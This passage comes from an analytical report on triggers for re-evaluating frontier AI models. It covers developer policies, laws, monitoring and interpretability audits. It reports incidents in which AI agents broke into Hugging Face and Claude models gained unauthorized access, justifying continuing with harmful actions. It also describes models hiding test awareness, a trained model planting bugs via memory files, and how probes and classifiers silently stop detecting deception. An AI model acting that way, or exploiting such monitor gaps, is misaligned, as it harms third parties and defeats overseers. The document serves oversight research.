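The third statement is in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and concerns Model 2, an unreleased model that employees used heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

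Once such tests saturate, the verdict depends on which remaining measures staff trust. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The model had barely changed according to the index, but the second test shows a clear jump in the ability that matters for automated research. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the model's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it many general skills.

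The August report covered Model 2, so the model did not go unassessed. Mythos Preview was an easier case because the jump in capability was so obvious. Anthropic included a section in its system card on how the model changed the analysis in the previous Risk Report. It also published a separate analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on April 7, four months before the next Risk Report. Judgement-based triggers seem to work well for leaps of this size, but they are much less reliable for a model like Model 2 or for several small gains in a row.

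### A crossing that nobody could date

The automated-research threshold requires a developer to judge a quantity that even good data leave uncertain. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects that AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and if the trend would likely lead to further acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's position changed in the filings for its stock market listing.

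| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Coverage date of the August Risk Report |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened in the past |
| November 5 | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold |
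| November 9 | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

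METR had access to a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also described a true factor above 2 as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

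The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own estimate of the acceleration, which had an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards saying it had not yet been crossed by July 15. People with the same data can reasonably disagree about the date by months.

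Under such conditions, a trigger set at the central estimate will often fire late. A developer could instead start the assessment when the upper end of its interval reaches the threshold. With an interval of 1.3 to 3, the upper end would already have passed it. This approach would serve the same purpose as the old safety buffer, but it would cause more false alarms. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

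The word "expect" in the definition is useful because it allows the trigger to rest on a forecast. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a trigger based on forecasts can fire earlier than one based on results. However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when it expects it.

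The delay probably did little harm this time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters more when the next models arrive quickly.

### Who judges and who checks

Each of the three companies judges for itself whether a model it wants to release has changed enough to need more scrutiny. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind describes internal legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't specify which post decides whether a gain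 is material. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Outsiders can compare the written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria and criticised their vagueness. The words "material" and "significantly" have the same problem, since neither is defined by a number. But a study of documents can't show how well a company tests or how strictly it applies its rules, and a developer with a vague rule may still test every update.

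In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, and its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

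METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. This matters for triggers because a developer may use evidence as weak as the report's to decide that a more thorough assessment isn't needed.

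METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also came late, a month after Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview, and it states that its findings don't apply to that model.

Access has varied since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. METR had much more data for the study of AI acceleration published in November, including forecasts and staff interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but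 the redactions leave the public with little means of checking METR's verdict.

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at Anthropic, can request one at other times. It is unclear whether the November determination makes a review mandatory, because the requirement depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, while Anthropic based its determination on future models and the overall pace.

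Anthropic has also committed to a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the main steps in its policy, which excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review. The review can therefore catch a missed deadline, but not a failure to recognize that a model has changed. Suppose Northgate has the same rules and starts using a new model internally on March 1. On June 1, it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and on June 25 it publishes its analysis. The reviewer would find that Northgate met the 30-day limit with six days to spare, even though employees had been using the model for 116 days. To find out whether Northgate should have made its determination in March, someone would have to examine the test results it had at the time.

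## Triggers fired by incidents, new uses and legal duties

Under some rules, a new use, a legal duty or an incident can trigger a re-evaluation even if the model has not grown or improved since its last assessment.

### Changes of use

Suppose Northgate, the invented company, assessed a model in January as a chatbot without tools. Any of these later decisions could make the assessment out of date:

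- Northgate lets customers fine-tune the model. A customer could train away its refusals, and a probe fitted to the January model may not work on the customers' versions.
- Northgate publishes the weights. Anyone can then run the model without Northgate's filters, and Northgate can't take it back if a later test finds a problem.
- Northgate lets the model browse the web and run code. The model can now carry out a cyberattack that it could previously only describe.
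- Northgate uses the model for most of its own research. If the model does something harmful in one of every million tasks, a thousand tasks a day would lead to one harmful act in about three years. Two million tasks a day would lead to two every day.

Repeating the January tests would not be enough. Before publishing the weights, for example, Northgate should test a version it has deliberately trained not to refuse harmful requests, because attackers could train one too. A change-of-use trigger therefore has to specify which tests each change requires.

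Such triggers have an advantage over compute thresholds because the developer makes the change itself and knows the date in advance, so it can test the model first. Testing first is essential when publishing weights, the only one of the four decisions that Northgate can't reverse.

Internal use is harder to handle, because a company wants to start using a new model as soon as it works. Anthropic now holds a formal review before it deploys a model internally, and it first used Model 2, its unreleased internal model, only in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes both steps, but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key staff. Its evidence also comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. He suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which may pose the greatest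 danger.

### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before placing such a model on the market. The report describes the model's risks, how the developer analysed them and what it has done to reduce them.

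The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The developer must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

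This trigger suits interpretability audits better than developers' own triggers do, because it refers to the developer's justification as well as the model's capabilities. Unlike Google DeepMind's rule, it would apply if an update merely broke a probe that Northgate's Model Report relied on.

The Code also requires developers to report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident ends. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The European Commission could start enforcing the rules from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,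 whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

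New York modelled much of its RAISE Act on the Californian law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The Californian law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so developers again have to judge whether a model has changed enough. It also leaves the choice of tests to each developer's framework. But a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its published framework, so a promise to retest a model can become legally binding. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million.

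### How OpenAI turned the rules into procedure

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28. It contains several triggers, some much firmer than others.

| What sets it off | What OpenAI does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks | Carries out a risk assessment, then updates the Model Report as appropriate | None stated |
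| Six months pass | Decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update | Every six months |
| OpenAI releases an updated model, or a model's risks may have changed | May run lighter evaluations | None stated |
| Twelve months pass | Reviews the framework itself | Every 12 months |

The six-month rule requires a decision, but not necessarily a new report. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

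The exception for a planned release could let a report go out of date. Suppose Northgate adopts the same rule and skips an update because a better model is three weeks away. If the release is then delayed by two months, the old model stays in use with a report that is almost nine months old.

The exception for unchanged capabilities could also let Northgate skip an update after its probes have stopped working. The first trigger in the table should still apply, because the case for accepting the risks would have weakened. But that trigger depends on someone noticing the problem, and the scheduled review might not reveal it.

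OpenAI's framework offers a partial solution. When the company accepts a model's risks, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. Northgate could use such a document to specify how accurate a probe must remain, and to require a new assessment if an update pushed the probe below that level.

The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under the Californian law. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains separate and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise made only in the older document would therefore probably not violate the official framework. This lets OpenAI promise more than the law demands without risking a fine, but some of its more ambitious triggers may have no legal force.

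### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents during an evaluation. On-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained access to other third parties' environments.

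OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some models, but not of the one that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had decided which models to watch more closely based on its judgement of their capabilities.

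The incident led OpenAI to pause research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. While securing its research systems, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A different trigger fired in early August. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early evaluations of Astra, a model that played no part in the breach, could not rule out the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused all work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause followed from an existing rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires sufficient safeguards even during development once a model is at that level.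 The threshold worked as intended, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger instead of waiting for proof.

On August 18, OpenAI announced broader changes. It would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided more of that evidence. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. It is less clear who will apply the new version. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

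The new monitoring system includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed Astra by some weeks.

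OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company describes tighter requirements for the training environment but gives no numerical standard for how much evidence of alignment was enough. Outsiders can see that the trigger led to a pause, but they can't check the condition for ending it.

OpenAI also built a test from the incident that gives models extremely hard security tasks and a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had focused Astra's training on staying within its authorised scope, so the result may be weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

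### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

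Anthropic still seemed confident in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But in September, Anthropic published a more thorough assessment and changed its account of what had gone wrong.

The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. It considered the incidents serious cases of misalignment, but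 not a new kind, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned tasks.

Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When Claude Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the environment was real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also analysed the model's activations, which weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. This interpretability evidence supported the new conclusion but was too weak to establish it alone.

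Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The incidents had occurred in evaluations that it regularly runs before releases, so its own transcripts already contained some of the evidence. A trigger that only repeated the same tests might have produced more unread transcripts. The audit results had been too favourable from the start, rather than outdated by a later change in the models, so a rule for detecting change could not have corrected them.

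The first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, seven months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic's new tests include a misconfigured security exercise that models can't solve without leaving its permitted scope. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic has also given METR wide access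 for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Eleven months without filters

In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure unrelated to any change in a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block bioweapons help did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The system didn't log suspicious messages either, so the usual records showed no sign of a problem.

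Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message people had sent during this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks similar problems are now more likely to exist. Its February Risk Report did not cover the platforms, and the company has since corrected the risk level it gave for that time from "very low" to "low".

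No trigger based on a model's compute, capability or internals would have caught this. Anthropic could have fully reassessed every model and tested the classifiers during those eleven months without discovering that the classifiers weren't running on one of the routes to its models.

A regular check of coverage could have found the gap much sooner. Once a week, Northgate could send a harmless test message through every route to its models and confirm that its filters block it. If a filter didn't respond, or the log stayed empty, Northgate would close that route until it had fixed the problem. The gap would then last about a week instead of eleven months. The same check would work for a monitor that reads activations, which also can't catch anything in traffic that doesn't reach it. But Northgate would need a complete list of routes, and Anthropic's February report shows how easily a company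 can overlook one.

### Acting on earlier warnings

Incidents are the triggers that have most clearly changed what developers do. Between July and September, they led OpenAI to pause training and expand its monitoring, and Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of transcripts and add new tests. A developer would find it much harder to dismiss a break-in at another company than to argue that a model's improvement falls just short of "material".

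An incident trigger fires only after the evidence has failed, and by then someone other than the developer may have been harmed. It also can't fire until somebody notices the incident, which took Anthropic between three and seven months in the cases above.

Developers could respond earlier by treating alerts and near misses as triggers. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27 and investigated, it might have prevented the July breach. False alarms need not cause long delays if only the affected activity stops. Suppose Northgate gets 100 serious alerts a year and needs half an hour to clear each one. It would lose 50 hours of work on individual runs, much less than it would lose in a two-week pause.

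Developers can also respond to one another's incidents, as Anthropic did within two days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists incidents elsewhere in the industry among the factors to consider when OpenAI reviews the framework, but it requires that review only once a year.

Lawmakers have been slower to count incidents that occur during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on July 23, cites the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill would therefore probably not have required a report on the breach or on any of Anthropic's four incidents.

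## What interpretability audits contain today and what each part depends on

Developers use interpretability to look for hidden goals before release, to raise alarms while models are working, and to investigate incidents, as Anthropic did after its models gained access to real systems. So far, evidence from interpretability mostly supports conclusions drawn from the models' behaviour.

### What Anthropic examined in Claude Opus 4.6

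Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model was very unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims it would pursue consistently across many situations. To argue this, Anthropic had to show that the model couldn't have hidden such goals from its tests. It offered seven kinds of evidence, including interpretability.

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, working partly by hand and partly with semi-automated AI agents. One of their tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. It revealed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*.

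Anthropic thought the investigation would probably have caught harmful goals that were active in a wide range of situations. It did not expect to catch goals that were active only in situations the researchers hadn't studied. For example, a model might plant bugs only in code belonging to one bank. If the researchers never show it that bank's code, the relevant activity may never occur, in which case even a perfect tool would find nothing.

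Anthropic also altered the model's internal activity during tests. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, which had a moderate effect on its behaviour. To suppress this suspicion, Anthropic used steering vectors, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to some property. One simple way to find such a direction is to average the activations on prompts that look like tests and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. While the model runs, software then replaces each activation *h* with

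*h′ = h − αv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets how strongly the software suppresses the property. If the model behaves worse with steering, its normal test results may have been too favourable. If nothing changes, the model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, or the vector may have failed to remove the suspicion. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations important to its argument both with and without steering.

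Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans. Without the interpretability work, most of the argument would remain, including the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and the company's experience with earlier models.

The loss would be greater for some risks than for others. Anthropic considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. In one, the model deliberately does poor work on safety research. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak protection against this and the model's lack of inclination to do it as strong protection. The assessment of this risk therefore depends mostly on evidence about the model's goals, including evidence from interpretability.

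### What changed with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used steering again in its April analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose hidden misalignment. It also hadn't used steering in its most realistic tests, where the model worked with real tools on isolated computers. To guard against a model that behaves well only in tests, Anthropic relied mainly on data from real internal use.

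Some of that data came from earlier versions of the model. All of the severe incidents Anthropic observed, in which the model took reckless measures to complete a task, involved versions from before some of its most effective training changes. The final model probably behaves better as a result, but it also has different weights. If a steering vector came from an earlier version, Anthropic would have needed to check that it still worked on the final one.

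In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to count in the newer one's favour. It added that it was reassured by its "limited" interpretability work on recent models. In its April analysis, it gave this kind of argument less weight because capability had increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. This is in effect an informal rule that evidence from older models counts for less after a larger gain in capability. The rule is sensible, but a gain in capability is only a rough guide to how much a model's internals have changed.

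Anthropic also tested its audit on models it had trained to misbehave. The audit caught such models in three exercises but missed the one in the fourth. That model introduced bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, which didn't happen during the audit. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the behaviour. The company pointed out that a real model with this flaw would cause no harm until its use changed, for example if staff gave it a new tool. A change of use can therefore make an audit out of date even if the model and the interpretability tools stay the same.

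The earlier exercises had a different limitation because they used weaker models. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't fully repeated them with its newest auditing tools or its most capable models. This matters because an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the same methods would have found a problem in a model of similar ability.

### How a conclusion carries over to later models

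Anthropic based its August Risk Report mainly on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2. It argued that severe, hidden misalignment across most situations was very unlikely in these models, for four reasons:

- Experience with earlier models
- Experience with training processes that researchers had deliberately designed to go wrong
- The way Anthropic had trained these particular models
- The alignment assessment of the models

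None of these headings mentions interpretability, which was one part of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.6. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic had given its interpretability investigations their own subsection. Headings are weak evidence of how much work took place. But if interpretability findings are only part of one of the four reasons, they can become outdated without changing the overall conclusion.

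Conclusions can also outlast the models they were based on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes new tests of that model. But Anthropic wrote that its assessment of the overall risk from misalignment remained "low", as set out in the August Risk Report, which covered the situation as of July 15.

This is reasonable for a broad judgement about risk, since Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, but not for a finding about a model's internals. The two models have different weights, so if researchers had identified a feature for deception in Mythos 5, they would have to find it again in Opus 5.5.

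Anthropic has sometimes assessed variants of a model separately. Its February Risk Report includes alignment assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of Claude Gov, a variant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interpretability audits also need to assess variants separately.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI relies on internal activity more continuously. Its new monitoring system starts with activation classifiers, which run on every token (a word or word fragment) that a model generates. Later stages use more resources.

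The classifiers can run so often because the model has already calculated the activations they read. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 200 billion arithmetic operations. A simple classifier that reads an activation of 10,000 numbers needs about 20,000 operations, or one ten-millionth as many. If OpenAI's classifiers are similarly small, most of the 20% that monitoring adds to its computing costs must come from the later stages.

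A cheap first stage has to strike a balance between missed problems and false alarms. Suppose Northgate, the invented company, runs a classifier on a billion tokens a day, and it flags one in 100,000. The next stage then has to examine 10,000 tokens. After an update to the model, one of two things might happen:

- The classifier flags one token in 1,000. The next stage receives a million tokens, and staff quickly notice that something is wrong.
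- The classifier flags one token in ten million. The next stage receives only 100, and staff may conclude that the new model behaves better.

The second case is more dangerous because the failure goes unnoticed. If the later stages examine only what the classifier flags, they can't correct the mistake.

When a classifier monitors a model during reinforcement learning, the model's weights keep changing while the classifier stays the same. The classifier may so work on the first day of a long run and fail on the thirtieth, with no release in between to prompt a check.

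A failed classifier would affect OpenAI's monitoring immediately, whereas a failed probe in a pre-release audit would weaken one of several arguments. The amount of computing power a developer uses for monitoring is weak evidence of how reliable the first stage is.

### Why developers are relying on internals more

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a complete explanation of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

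Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

Anthropic made this change partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Incidents have also made it more important to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

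Tools that translate activations into text have improved enough that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on them, but its team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given how often their output contains false claims. They can still be a useful additional check, especially when there is no mention of a problem in the model's written reasoning.

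The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

Developers are therefore likely to give interpretability more weight just as models are changing quickly. If written reasoning stops being useful, a monitor that is only a backup today may become much more important, and it will matter more whether anyone has checked it since the last model update.

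### What each kind of evidence depends on

Every interpretability result depends on several things that can change independently. The table gives an example of how Northgate could break each one.

| Dependency | Evidence that relies on it | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and interpreters trained on the model | Northgate fine-tunes the model, or rounds its weights to make it cheaper to run |
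| Chosen layer | Any tool fitted to a particular layer | Northgate distils the model from 60 layers to 30, so a probe for layer 40 has nothing to read |
| Labelled examples | Probes and many steering vectors | Northgate's new tests look like office work, while all the labelled tests look like exams |
| Learned dictionary | Findings and alarms based on particular features | Northgate trains a new sparse autoencoder, and feature 8,112 no longer responds to explosives |
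| Interpreter model and its prompt | Answers from activation oracles and other written explanations | Northgate replaces its oracle, or words its question differently |
| Test inputs | Any finding that something is absent | Northgate gives the model a memory file that it didn't have during the audit |

A change in the weights can silence a probe even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Recall that a probe calculates a score, *Wh + b*, and turns it into a probability. Suppose the score for a deceptive answer is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9, and Northgate has set the alarm at 0.8. Fine-tuning then shifts the activation by a vector *δ*, so the new score is

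*W(h + δ) + b = (Wh + b) + Wδ*

If *Wδ* is −2, the score falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55. The model is as deceptive as before, but the alarm no longer sounds. If *δ* is large but *Wδ* is close to zero, the probe still works. The size of the change in the activations therefore doesn't determine whether a particular probe has failed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in real models.

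Labelled examples can go out of date without any change to the weights. Suppose Northgate labels its examples by checking whether the model wrote "this looks like a test". As models write down less of their reasoning, more of the examples labelled "no suspicion" will come from a model that did suspect a test. A probe fitted to these labels would learn to detect only the suspicion that the model writes down.

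A software update can be enough to change the interpreter. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It applies one matrix to the activations at each layer. Researchers calculate this matrix by averaging derivatives over many text positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups the activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and learns how to combine them, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor results.

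The J++ lens still uses a single matrix for each layer, so it can replace the old lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If Northgate installed it between the January and July audits, the results might differ even if the model and prompts were the same. An auditor who didn't know about the replacement could attribute the difference to a change in the model.

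Test inputs matter most when an audit finds nothing. If Northgate sees its model plan to deceive a customer, it has a reason to act, and later tests with other prompts can't undo that finding about that version of the model. But a finding of no plans to deceive depends on the prompts the auditors chose, so Northgate needs to recheck it whenever the model starts to receive a new kind of input.

One part of an audit can also depend on another. For example, an auditor might use a natural language autoencoder to discover that a model recognises tests, then make a steering vector to suppress that recognition. The developer might then run its behavioural tests with the vector and include the results in a safety case. If fine-tuning stops the vector from working, those results are out of date too, even though they look like ordinary measurements of behaviour.

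Audits also depend on how the model was trained. If a developer rewards a model for passing a monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving well. Anthropic wrote in April that it does not train its models against monitors that read activations. It disclosed two exceptions for written reasoning. One was an error that gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes.

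The same error had affected Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had trusted that model's written reasoning partly because it believed it had not directly trained the model to make its reasoning look a particular way. The model hadn't changed by April, but Anthropic now had less reason to trust some of its evidence. A similar discovery about activation monitors should prompt a new audit even if the model, tools and inputs are the same.

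Some of these problems take much less work to fix than others. Northgate can run its stored prompts through an updated model and fit a new probe automatically. An open-ended investigation like the one for Opus 4.6 takes researchers weeks, and its results depend partly on which leads they follow. A developer that repeats only the automatic part will have up-to-date probes but may miss problems that nobody had thought to label.

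### When developers must repeat the work

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's plan for models that reach the automated-research threshold promises systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The policy's main text contains no rule for when interpretability work must be repeated.

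Anthropic determined in November that it had met this threshold, so the promise now applies. But the policy doesn't define "meaningfully" or specify which tools the assessments must include. It also sets no trigger for the interpretability work, such as a new set of weights or a new interpreter. A single investigation of one model could arguably satisfy the wording.

Other rules in the policy make some repetition likely, because each regular Risk Report must include alignment evaluations of the models it covers. The company may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, which saves work when assessing how dangerous they are. But two models with similar abilities and behaviour may still need separate interpretability probes.

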